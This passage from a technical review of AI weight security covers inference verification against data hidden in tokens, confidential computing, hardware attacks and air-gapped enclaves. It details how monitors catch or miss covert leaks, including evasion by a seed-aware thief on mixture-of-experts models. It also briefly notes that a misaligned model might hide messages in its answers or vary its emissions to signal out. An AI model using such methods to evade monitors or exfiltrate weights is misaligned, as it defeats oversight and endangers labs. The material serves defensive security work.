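The factor of 200 assumes a thief who uses all 16 or so bits per token, which would produce gibberish that any filter could catch. A thief who wrote normal-looking text might manage around one bit per token. The check limits thieves to 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token, so it slows this thief by a factor of about 12.

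Long prompts, of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens, weakened the check only slightly, but prompts chosen by the thief are a bigger problem. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, found that with such prompts the check slows the thief by a factor of only 60 to 118, and recommends thresholds that adjust to how predictable the text is at each point.

### Adding up weak evidence

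The original paper leaves each lab to decide how many flagged tokens justify an alarm. In October 2026, Ines Ortega-Fernandez, Mateusz Kowalczyk and Keri Warr showed how much this choice matters in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. They first tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first dangerous token. Within 250 answers, the alarm went off for at least 98% of honest traffic streams on every model, but it never went off for a thief who didn't know the seed. Rounding errors in honest traffic occasionally produced a dangerous token, while the thief used only tokens near the top of the model's ranking, which count as suspicious rather than dangerous.

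On Qwen3-30B-A3B this undetected thief could send about 0.12 bits per token, or roughly 0.75% of the maximum. That is more than the 0.5% in the original result, which suggests that a lab must also act on suspicious tokens to achieve the 200-fold slowdown.

The follow-up's alternative is a running score for the evidence. The score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by a factor after each answer. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a wide mismatch, which rounding rarely explains. The monitor could multiply the score by 2.8 after an answer with such a mismatch and by 0.8 after any other. If 10% of answers had one, the score would stay the same on average, since 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1. If a thief raised the proportion to 30%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 35 answers.

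The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. A theorem from 1939 guarantees that honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever causing a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. The team allowed another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rate, which brings the limit on false alarms to 1%. The real monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different width of gap, and adjusts the factors as it runs.

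| Model | Design | Honest tokens that mismatch | Thief without the seed: typical number of answers before the alarm | Thief with the seed: highest leak tested, bits per token | Thief with the seed: streams caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Standard | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | Standard | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |
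| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |

In these tests, the monitor raised no false alarms and always caught a thief who didn't know the seed. A thief who knows the seed can work out where the near-ties are and hide data only there. The monitor caught this on the two standard models at the higher leak rates, but almost never on the mixture-of-experts models, whose honest runs already contain many wide-gap mismatches. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to conclude that the mixture-of-experts design caused the difference.

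If each token leaks 0.03 bits, a service that sends out a terabyte of text a day (about 250 billion tokens) gives a thief just under a gigabyte a day. Stealing a 1-terabyte model at that rate would take almost three years, or about two months if the thief first shrank it to a sixteenth of its size. Stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in this test, so a lab shouldn't keep valuable keys on an inference server.

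The test was also small. The team estimated each honest rate from only 125 answers, so they had to allow a wide margin for error. A lab could use millions of answers, which should expose slower leaks.

### Other ways to check an answer

The easiest alternative to run is a text filter that measures how probable an answer is under the model and blocks improbable ones. It would stop gibberish, but a careful thief can hide data in probable text. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved a theorem in 2002 which implies that, if standard cryptography is sound, for any practical filter there is some way of hiding data that the filter will flag hardly more often than honest text. The seed helps because it leaves very few acceptable answers to a question that would otherwise have many.

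Distribution tests compare a large set of answers with what the model normally produces. They can also miss altered answers, because many different texts have the same statistics. Karvonen and colleagues showed this by running a cheaper, less precise version of a model on a server and adjusting the randomness of its answers until their average probability matched that of the original model's answers. A test based on that average then did little better than chance, but the seeded check still found the difference.

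Activation fingerprints record some of the model's internal values as it processes a text. The best known, TOPLOC, keeps the 128 largest values from the last layer, and the verifier recalculates them. A match is good evidence that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A thief could write any text, run the real model over it and produce fingerprints that match.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a server performed a certain calculation. Another machine can check the certificate without repeating the calculation. This method gives the strongest guarantee but needs by far the most computation. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Newer systems can prove about a hundred tokens a minute for small models. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic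 Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) are trying to greatly reduce the computation required. Even so, proving the answers of a large public service is still far from practical.

| Method | Main cost | What it establishes | Hidden data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Very low | The text is about as probable as normal text | Catches only crude attempts |
| Distribution test | Many answers; one test uses 100 reference answers per prompt | The answers have the model's usual statistics | Easy to evade |
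| Activation fingerprint | Typically 5 to 20 bytes per token, plus a re-run | The right model processed this text | Does not check the choice of words |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 44 minutes per token in the example above | The server did the stated calculation | Almost no room, if the proof covers the choice of each token |
| Re-running with the seed | One pass over each sampled answer | The seed gives these words, apart from rounding | Little room |

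*DiFR* uses the same scoring method as the weight-theft paper, but it lets customers and providers check that a service runs the model it advertises. It needed about 300 tokens to detect a model stored at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16. A second version, which uses compressed fingerprints, needed only two.

A check that detects tampering should also detect some server faults, such as one Anthropic disclosed in 2025, which gives labs an everyday reason to build it. That fault stopped Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English questions got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. It took weeks to find.

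### What the check takes for granted

The guarantee covers only the text of the answers. A thief who can vary the delay between tokens, for example, could send data in the timing, so Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest sending answers at a steady pace. The logs also have to match what was actually sent. To make later changes to the logs detectable, the team proposes storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each record in a ledger that several systems check independently.

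The seed also needs protection, because Theorem 5.1 holds if the thief knows the seed but not if the thief can choose it. A server that can try many seeds can pick one whose correct answer happens to carry the hidden data, and a re-run would find nothing wrong. The paper's threat model lets outsiders set seeds through the public interface, but its list of assumptions rules that out. A lab should follow the stricter assumption and generate the seeds on a separate trusted machine.

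The statistical monitor has to learn what legitimate traffic looks like during a period when nobody has tampered with the server. If a thief is already leaking data during that period, the monitor will treat the leak as normal.

The check compares the server's answers with a re-run of the model, so it only works if the model itself isn't leaking data. If a misaligned model hid messages in its answers, the re-run would reproduce them and the answers would still pass the check.

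### Work that remains

No frontier lab appears to have announced that it runs this kind of check. The original paper thanks Jacob Lagerros for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but gives no details. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-authored that paper, as well as *DiFR* and the October 2026 follow-up, so at least one lab employs someone who knows the method well.

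The most useful next step would be a trial on a frontier model serving real users, since the largest model in any of these three papers has 32 billion parameters. The lab would re-run a sample of its traffic, measure how often honest tokens mismatch, and publish how many bits a thief could still hide in the answers. The trial would have to handle speculative decoding, a common speedup in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Both original papers describe how to adapt the check for this, but neither tests the adaptation. The trial could also test thresholds that adjust to the text, the subject of a companion paper by Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr due at a security workshop in December 2026.

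Making inference more reproducible would leave less room for hidden data. If every run gave exactly the same result, a single mismatch would prove a fault or a theft. Engineers can already achieve this on fixed hardware, but the methods have drawbacks. Gond and colleagues explain that processing requests separately makes a service much slower, while software that gives the same result for any batch size requires engineers to rewrite the basic routines and adds a fixed overhead. Their system, LLM-42, is meant to avoid both problems. A lab could also start by using the same chips and software for serving and checking. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, *DiFR* had trouble detecting small changes when it had to tolerate differences between two kinds of GPU, but not when the hardware matched.

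Checks for images and audio are largely unexplored, although both can hide far more data than text. Many image generators also start from random numbers, which a lab could record and reuse to regenerate an image for comparison. But an image consists of millions of values, and rounding may slightly change many of them between runs, so a thief could still have much more room to hide data than in text. The first step would be to measure how much images without hidden data vary between runs.

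The verification server needs the most careful engineering, because it holds another copy of the weights and an intruder who controls it can approve anything. It doesn't have to be fast, so a lab can run it on simple code that rarely changes. The lab can also cut it off from nearly all networks and let it send out only a verdict. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also suggest running several independent verifiers under separate teams, or using protected hardware that can prove which code it is running.

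## Keeping weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip

Egress limits and inference verification are designed for cases where an intruder can already read the weights on an inference server. Confidential computing is meant to keep the intruder from reading them. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and the hardware decrypts them only in a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read.

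RAND's 2024 report strongly recommends keeping weights encrypted everywhere outside the chip for SL4 and SL5. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (now Irregular), lists RAND's conditions. The protected area where the weights are decrypted must resist physical attack. The decryption key must be generated inside that area and never leave it. The area may run only code that has been specified, audited and signed in advance. Commercial accelerators do not yet meet the condition on physical attack.

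### The route of a weights file

The lab first encrypts the finished weights and can then keep the file in ordinary cloud storage. It gives the key to a key server, a system that holds keys and controls who can use them.

To run the model, a host machine starts a protected area and loads a small program into it. As the machine starts up, a security chip takes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece of software before that software runs, and adds it to a running value:

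new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next component)

A change to any component changes the final value. The chip signs that value with a private key that traces back to its manufacturer, and this signed statement is the attestation. The attestation also includes a new public key, whose private half stays inside the protected area.

The key server checks the signature and compares the value with that of the approved program. If they match, it encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only the protected area can open it. The host's operating system relays these messages but cannot decrypt the key. The program in the protected area decrypts the weights, passes them to the accelerator, and encrypts the model's answers before they leave.

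With NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, the protected area spans the main processor and the accelerator. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how data moves between the two. The processor's half encrypts the data again with a temporary key and puts it in shared memory that the host can see. The accelerator then fetches the data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory.

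| Stage | Who is shut out | Who is not |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | Anyone who copies the file without the key, including the cloud company's storage staff | Anyone who obtains the key, now or later |
| Release of the key | A host with altered software | Anyone who can change the key server's rules or forge an attestation |
| Weights in the processor's protected area | Other tenants, cloud administrators, a hacked operating system on the host | An intruder who finds a flaw in the approved program |
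| Transfer to the accelerator | Someone tapping the connection | Someone who only needs the timing and size of transfers |
| Weights in the accelerator's memory | Software on the host | Someone who can probe the chip, or plant code in its firmware |
| Encrypted answers | The host and the network | The customer, who can use the answers for distillation |

The key server is an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a hypothetical lab that keeps its encrypted weights and its keys with the same cloud company. An attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account can get permission to decrypt the weights with a simple edit to the key server's rules, without breaking any encryption. The lab could run a key server on its own machines instead, but building a secure one is difficult. RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 in effect require a key server inside the protected area. Some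 protected areas have no permanent storage, so the lab may have to keep such an area running all the time to preserve the key.

A lab can also take simpler precautions, such as keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load weights. It also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the loading program. Otherwise an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, break into it and ask for the key.

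The encrypted file still needs guarding. If a lab stores it carelessly, a thief can copy it and then needs only the key, which is small enough to get past an egress limit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that a thief could keep the file for years, hoping someone breaks the encryption. It makes sense to keep encrypted copies behind the egress limit too, and to use different keys for different copies.

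### What companies have built

NVIDIA brought confidential computing to accelerators in 2023 with its Hopper chips, which include the H100. According to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), this was the first GPU family to support it. Customers can run their existing programs unchanged, but the host needs a main processor with its own protected mode, such as one from Intel or AMD. The hypervisor, the software that divides a machine between tenants, must also support the mode, according to *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025).

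The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the processor and the accelerator, and from a short delay each time the accelerator starts a calculation (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, *Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). The weights cross this connection only once, when the model loads, so inference can run at nearly full speed afterwards. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports near-normal throughput under the right workloads, while *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) puts the added latency at roughly 10% to 20%. Both can be true because throughput is the amount of text a machine produces per second, while latency is how long a user waits.

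In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* called for accelerators that can prove they are genuine, and for weights that stay encrypted until they reach one. A month later Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Its main purpose is to protect users' data. A device sends a request only to servers that can prove they run software Apple has published for inspection. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) describes Apple's system as isolating a whole server and depending on Apple's own chips.

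Demand for private AI services could end up funding weight security. A LessWrong post, *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, points out that the same protections would keep a thief from reading users' questions and from reaching the weights. The post gives a 70% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system the company was developing in 2025. Most of the inference server's code changes often, so Anthropic leaves it outside the protected area. A small loader on a separate virtual machine handles the decrypted weights, and it accepts only programs that several engineers have reviewed and a build server has signed. Someone who breaks into the rest of the server should therefore be unable to read the weights.

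Anthropic would still have to trust its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. It wrote that the means of sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator "aren't well established as of yet". It called the work early and gave no speed figures. It was also considering an egress limit in the loader.

If a lab uses several kinds of chip, a thief can target whichever copy of the weights has the weakest protection. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1, notes that Anthropic trains and runs models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's, and that Google's did not yet support confidential computing.

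### Isolation that depends on the main processor

The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that protect the weights even after an intruder has taken over the host. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips fall short because their memory isolation and code checks still depend on the main processor's protected area.

That area is a large target because it normally contains a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. Gu and colleagues point out that an intruder who gets into it can also undermine the accelerator's protection, and they cite twelve studies that found flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions.

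*Ascend-CC* shows that an accelerator can do without a trusted processor. Dhar and colleagues, at Huawei and ETH Zurich, modified the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A. The lab agrees on a key directly with the accelerator, and the host only ever handles encrypted files. It works in a fixed order:

1. The host copies the encrypted weights and the user's encrypted question into the accelerator's memory.
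2. The accelerator cuts off the host's access to that memory.
3. It checks the list of operations it is about to run, and then decrypts the weights and the question.
4. It runs the model and encrypts the answer.
5. It lets the host collect the encrypted answer and nothing else.

If the second step fails, the accelerator stops without decrypting anything. With Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the protection generally slowed inference by less than 0.1%. With a much smaller model, the slowdown was 0.9% for inputs of about 2,000 tokens and 16% for inputs of 50 tokens, because encryption adds a fixed delay that is a larger share of a short calculation.

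These numbers are encouraging, but they come from a small test with a batch size of one and models far smaller than those of frontier labs. The weights also sit unencrypted in the accelerator's memory while the model runs, and the study excludes side-channel attacks.

The next project is to persuade other accelerator makers to build in the same isolation. Huawei's researchers needed no new hardware, so some existing chips might need only new firmware. But these chips accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so an outside team can't install its own. Anthropic has made a related appeal to hardware designers, because a chip that can prove its own integrity would greatly reduce how much other equipment a lab has to trust.

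### Permitted operations that add up to a theft

An accelerator runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply two tables of numbers, and another might copy a result to the host. Even if the accelerator runs only signed kernels, a hacked host may still control their order and the memory they work on. It could use the copying kernel to send itself a block of weights instead of the result. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

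*Ascend-CC* prevents the host from running an altered sequence of kernels. The model's owner computes a cryptographic code over the kernels in their correct order, and the accelerator recomputes the code before it decrypts the weights. If the host has added, removed or rearranged anything, the accelerator will not run. The accelerator also rejects any request to copy memory that holds unencrypted weights.

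The other approach is to join many small operations into one larger program, a fused kernel, so that the host has fewer pieces to recombine. Someone then has to verify that the fused kernel cannot leak weights, alone or in combination with others. The SL5 draft says this could work without the chip maker's help but may be harder for the lab to implement. The draft does not settle whether either approach can handle training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, where the operations vary much more than in ordinary inference.

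A small team could start now by taking an open model, writing its inference code as a few fused kernels, and trying to prove that the kernels write nothing to the host except the chosen tokens. The team would learn how much speed this design loses and how much of the code is too hard to verify. Even if the kernels were perfect, an attacker could hide data in the choice of tokens, so the lab would still need inference verification.

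### Links between chips

Leading models are too large for one accelerator, so they run on several chips that constantly exchange data. Chrapek and colleagues report that the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so a secure system has to send this traffic through the host. Blackwell chips add encryption to these links, but no cloud provider offered the Blackwell B100 with its confidential mode when they wrote, so they could not measure the overhead.

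According to Jain and colleagues, the largest protected group is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which covers a full rack of accelerators. NVIDIA's protection does not cover traffic between racks, which travels over ordinary networks. A single machine without confidential computing is enough to break the protection.

The SL5 draft would require accelerators to encrypt everything they send each other and to check each other's identity without relying on the host. Only chip makers can add this to the fastest links. For the slower traffic between racks, a lab could try encryption in network equipment or software and measure how much it slows a large model.

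### Attacks on the hardware itself

NVIDIA does not guarantee protection against sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside. Gu and colleagues consider this attack difficult and very likely to destroy the chip. The main processor's memory is easier to reach because it usually sits on separate modules that plug into the board.

In October 2025, academic researchers in the United States published TEE.fail, an attack that used this weakness. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between an up-to-date processor and its memory. Intel's and AMD's protected modes encrypt that memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The researchers used these patterns to recover secret keys, including keys for signing attestations. Because NVIDIA's confidential mode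 relies on the processor, they could also make a machine appear to have a protected GPU when it did not. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix.

The attack matters even to a lab with well-guarded buildings, because a thief could buy a genuine processor, extract its signing key at home, and use it to ask the lab's key server for the weights. The lab can block this with little effort if its key server accepts attestations only from chips on a list of those it owns. Gu and colleagues note that every NVIDIA GPU has a unique identity certificate, which would make such a list practical. The thief would then have to attack one of the lab's own machines.

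Researchers disagree about whether NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators encrypt their own memory. Chrapek and colleagues write that they do. Jain and colleagues write that Hopper and Blackwell control access to the memory but leave the weights in it unencrypted, because encryption would slow every calculation too much. Neither team tested a Blackwell chip, and NVIDIA could settle the question by publishing a specification. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes an academic design called LITE that keeps data encrypted in the GPU's memory and caches.

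The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection wherever weights are unencrypted, including the parts of the chip that do the calculations. The hardware should detect an intrusion and might respond by erasing its data. A casing with a fine mesh of wires could protect a whole server by wiping the keys when someone cuts or drills through it. Small security devices that store keys already work this way. A server full of accelerators is much harder to enclose because it needs heavy cooling and regular repairs, so a first prototype should cover a single board.

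### Scrambling memory in software

*CloakLM*, published in June 2026 by a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tries to make stolen memory useless without encrypting it. The software that serves a model normally stores its weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them. A thief who captures the raw bytes can use that order to rebuild the model. CloakLM shuffles the order of the layers, scatters each layer across separate two-megabyte blocks, and fills the connection between processor and accelerator with harmless traffic to slow down copying.

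Jain and colleagues use a threat model that is almost the reverse of confidential computing's. They trust the host and its software completely. Their attacker is another tenant, another accelerator on the same links, or someone with a tapping device. Any of these can see raw memory or traffic, but not the map of where each piece belongs.

| Measurement | Ordinary serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
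| Share of Llama 3.1's address ranges in unbroken physical order | 91% | 2% |
| Largest model rebuilt from captured memory in about eight hours | 11 GB | Less than 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a small two-way classifier rebuilt from tapped traffic | About 90% | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Time to copy 48 GB from the accelerator | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

Responses were no slower in the tests. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and scattering the blocks added roughly 1.5 seconds per GPU.

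The results are strong against the two attacks the team tried, although they simulated the tapping device in software. The results are much weaker evidence that CloakLM protects against a thief who adapts. At 16 bits per weight, each two-megabyte block still holds about a million weights in their original order. The team's attack tried different arrangements until one worked, but a cleverer attacker might match blocks by the patterns in their numbers. The slower copying doesn't help much either, since a terabyte would still take only about three hours. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder. CloakLM could be a useful addition on rented machines without confidential computing, but it gives no protection against a hacked host.

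A good follow-up would be to give outside researchers captured CloakLM memory and challenge them to rebuild the model. The test would need only a few GPUs.

### Firmware that outsiders cannot inspect

All of these protections rely on firmware inside the accelerator. NVIDIA keeps most of its firmware secret, so Gu and colleagues had to work out what it does from patents, forum posts and the messages between chip and host.

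They found that the confidential mode blocks most of what it should. They read every position in the H100's control registers, about four million. With the mode switched on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned a value, and no public document explains what most of them do. Commands to the GPU's control processor had encrypted contents but unencrypted labels and queue positions, so an attacker on the host could follow the GPU's activity and perhaps repeat, reorder or drop commands. The duration of large transfers also revealed something about their size.

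None of these leaks exposed weights. But the team couldn't check how NVIDIA's closed software protects the weights on their way to the chip, which matters most here. The team also tested only one GPU at a time, because its machine did not support confidential mode across several GPUs. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

A few specialists could repeat this work on Blackwell and on groups of GPUs. A full review needs the source code, and a large customer could make access to it a condition of purchase. The reviewers would also have to confirm that the firmware on the chip matches the code they read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds for the loading program, which let several parties compile the same code and compare the results. The same method could work for firmware, but it would not reveal a chip altered during manufacture, which is a supply-chain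 security problem.

### What can start now

| Project | Who has to do it | When it could start |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators that shut out the host themselves | Chip makers | Years for new chips; perhaps sooner where firmware is enough |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Chip makers; network suppliers or labs for traffic between racks | Years for the fastest links; trials between racks now |
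| Tamper-responding casings | Server makers and hardware engineers; chip makers for protection inside the chip | Prototype now; years for a dependable product |
| Checked fused kernels | A lab or a small research team | Now, with an open model |
| Independent firmware review | Outside specialists, with the chip maker's code for a full review | Partial review now |
| A key server that accepts only the lab's own chips | The lab | Now |
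| Tests for newly delivered accelerators | The lab or a small team | Now |

The last row comes from the SL5 draft, which tells labs to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. The tests should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestations are valid, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A small team could write and publish these tests, and labs could then include them in their purchase contracts.

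Some groups have begun related work. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) announced a collaboration with the open-source Tinfoil project to develop confidential inference in public. An agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, listed talks at a July 2026 workshop by researchers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise on attestation involving several parties, and by one from Qualcomm on confidential computing with memory that also does calculations. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes building simple, single-purpose components and using mathematical proof to verify the critical ones. It argues that such a data centre could be built with proven technology, though it would have fixed software and limited connections, and calls for detailed designs and prototypes.

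The projects that depend on new chips have the tightest schedule. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers cannot influence the design after that. They also list whether suitable accelerators will be available as an open question for SL5. Labs that want chips with these features by 2028 or 2029 therefore need to give chip makers their requirements while the designs for those years can still change.

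## Isolated networks and buildings for the machines that hold weights

Protected chips still need a building and a network, which also take years to plan. The SL5 draft standard starts with an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. A thief can't log in remotely and has to get a person, a device or a signal across the gap.

Researchers work on the larger part of this network, the research network, which can join offices and data centres in different cities through encrypted links. It contains the weight enclaves, each in a single building, where the lab trains and runs its "covered models". Each lab decides which models are capable enough to count as covered, and can run the others outside the enclaves.

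This layout lets researchers work far from the data centre. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that it would be extremely hard to get leading engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines. The draft allows remote offices, for example in San Francisco, as long as they meet the same physical standard.

### A researcher's day

Under the draft, every machine able to reach protected information must be inside a hardened area called a Red Zone. A researcher trying a new training method would work there, leaving any phone outside, entering through a double door and using a computer with only wired connections. The rules also ban cameras, microphones and video calls, so the researcher would have to leave the zone for a video meeting.

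At least two authorised people must be in a Red Zone at all times, and anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort. Thiergart and colleagues reserve that clearance for people who look after the weights. Read literally, the rule means an ordinary researcher working there needs either a weight custodian's clearance or an escort all day. Offices will probably need a looser rule than machine rooms.

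The researcher also needs a new dataset from the internet but can't download it directly. The dataset first goes to a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where software checks it for content designed to sabotage or manipulate AI models. People review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

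The researcher can still run the first small experiment quickly, because the research network allows code that has not passed full human review, provided it runs on confined machines with few privileges. The researcher can also send questions to a covered model through a narrow interface and get text back.

Trying the method on a covered model takes longer, because the enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. The draft bans interactive coding there, so the researcher can't pause a failing program, look at its memory and try a fix. If the run fails, the researcher must work out why from the logs, change the code and submit it again. If testing and signing took four hours each time and a bug took five attempts to fix, the researcher would wait 20 hours, or about two and a half working days, for a fix that might otherwise take an afternoon.

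Test scores and progress graphs fit easily under the enclave's egress limit, but the limit may hamper interpretability research more than any other work in the lab. Interpretability researchers study the values a model calculates internally, and a model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte values per layer produces 2 megabytes of them for every token. Under the cap of 2.7 gigabytes a day from the earlier example, the whole lab could take out the values for about 1,350 tokens a day, or two or three pages of text. The analysis would therefore have to run inside the enclave as signed code, which makes it hard to explore the data freely.

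### What the building stops

The physical rules come from ICD 705, the US standard for rooms where intelligence staff handle secret material, known as SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities). A lab would apply only part of the standard. Which part depends on whether it wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of methods.

| Measure | How it works | What it stops |
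|---|---|---|
| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Soundproof, with no gaps around pipes or vents, and no windows unless safety codes require them | Break-ins that avoid the doors, and listening through the walls |
| Double entry doors | The two doors can't both be open, and sensors check that only one person is passing through | Following an authorised person in, or borrowing a badge |
| Alarms | Sensors cover the entrances and detect movement inside; guards respond within 5 minutes, or 15 if the material is locked away | Intruders who get past the doors |
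| Room shielding and power filters | Shielding keeps radio signals in, and the filters smooth out traces of activity in the power supply | Reading data from stray signals outside the building |
| Shielded racks | A second barrier surrounds the machines in the enclave | Stray signals reaching a device hidden inside the building |
| Guarded cables | Cables run through hardened pipes with alarms | Tapping or altering traffic that leaves the Red Zone |
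| Two encryptors in a row | Each link between sites passes through devices from two different makers | A flaw or a back door in one maker's product |

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves as its currents change, and a sensitive receiver nearby can sometimes recover data from them. Nevo lists these signals among the ways to reach weights in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The draft calls for shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, over a wide range of frequencies. Thiergart and colleagues also consider that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send a message.

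Some of the draft's rules are stricter than the government's. An ordinary SCIF needs guarded cables only for unencrypted traffic, while the draft requires them for all traffic leaving a weight enclave and its Red Zone. Others are weaker. The lab's own security chief or site manager certifies the rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. The strongest encryptors, which the National Security Agency certifies, are available only to the government and its contractors, so the draft accepts a lower commercial standard.

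An air gap also doesn't stop every attack. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that America's classified nuclear weapons systems are on closed, air-gapped networks but are still "not immune to cyberattacks". A lab would still have to bring in data, software updates and spare parts, and each delivery is an opportunity for an attacker.

### Training one model at several sites

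The draft's rules conflict most sharply with large training runs, which labs now spread across sites. Each group of accelerators trains on different text, and after every step the groups combine their gradients. A full gradient has one number per weight, showing how to adjust it, so it is about as large as the model. But the draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, and staff have to carry encrypted drives for any transfer above the egress limit.

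For example, if a model has 1 trillion parameters and its gradients take two bytes per parameter, each exchange is 2 terabytes. If the run takes 100 days and 100,000 steps, it completes one step every 86 seconds.

| How two sites exchange gradients | Time for one exchange | Exchanges in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link of about 185 gigabits per second | 86 seconds | 100,000 |
| Network capped at 2.7 gigabytes a day | About 2 years | None |
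| Drives, delivered once a day | 1 day | 100 |

If the sites still had to exchange gradients after every step, a training run that relied on carrying drives between them once a day would take 274 years. The problem is the delay rather than the drives' capacity, since a courier could easily carry 100 terabytes. Even one exchange a day is optimistic for distant sites, because staff have to fill the drives, transport them, check them on arrival and load the data.

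The alternative is for each site to train its own copy of the model for about 1,000 steps and then combine the changes once a day. The copies drift apart because each learns from different text. Combining them after 1,000 steps therefore doesn't give the same model as combining them after every step, and the lab loses some of the benefit of the second site. Whether the second site is worth using depends on how large that loss is.

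Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with gradients exchanged daily on drives as one answer, though they call it speculative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. This might suit the rule better because each site can spend much of its time generating attempts on its own. A lab could also train in only one enclave and have the others generate attempts with the previous day's weights, delivered on drives. The attempts are only text, so a cap of 2.7 gigabytes a day would let each enclave send about 675 million tokens. The attempts would come from a slightly out-of-date model, which could make them less useful.

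Under either plan, drives would be used every day, and they are one of the main ways to get malware across an air gap. An enclave that accepts them would need a very simple reader that reads numbers in one fixed format and never runs anything on the drive.

The draft leaves open whether any long-distance link can be secure against a state, even with several encryptors in series. If one can, labs might not need the drives. But a link that can exchange full gradients every 86 seconds can also carry a whole model in a minute or two. On that route, the weights would no longer be protected by the egress limit, only by the encryptors and the security of both enclaves.

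The simplest solution is to keep the whole run in one place. Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a lab could treat neighbouring buildings joined by guarded cables as one enclave, it might fit a large run on a single campus.

### Labs that also sell access

A lab can't serve customers online from a network with no internet connection. The SL5 draft avoids this problem by covering only development, training and internal use. Its main use case is a lab close to fully automating its AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most capable models to be worth more to such a lab for research than as products.

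The lab would keep its newest models in the enclaves and sell access to its other models from a separate, ordinary network. This protects a new model only until the lab wants to sell access to it, because the lab then has to copy the weights to public servers, which a thief can attack instead. If the lab uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, the enclave protects a six-month head start. After that, the weights are only as safe as the public servers. A lab whose competitors release models quickly may not be willing to wait even that long.

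In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open research question whether a lab can run models for users at SL5 at all. RAND thinks it can for some users. Its August 2026 report recommends secure inference data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These would have fixed software and limited connections, divide the system into strictly separate parts, and use one-way links.

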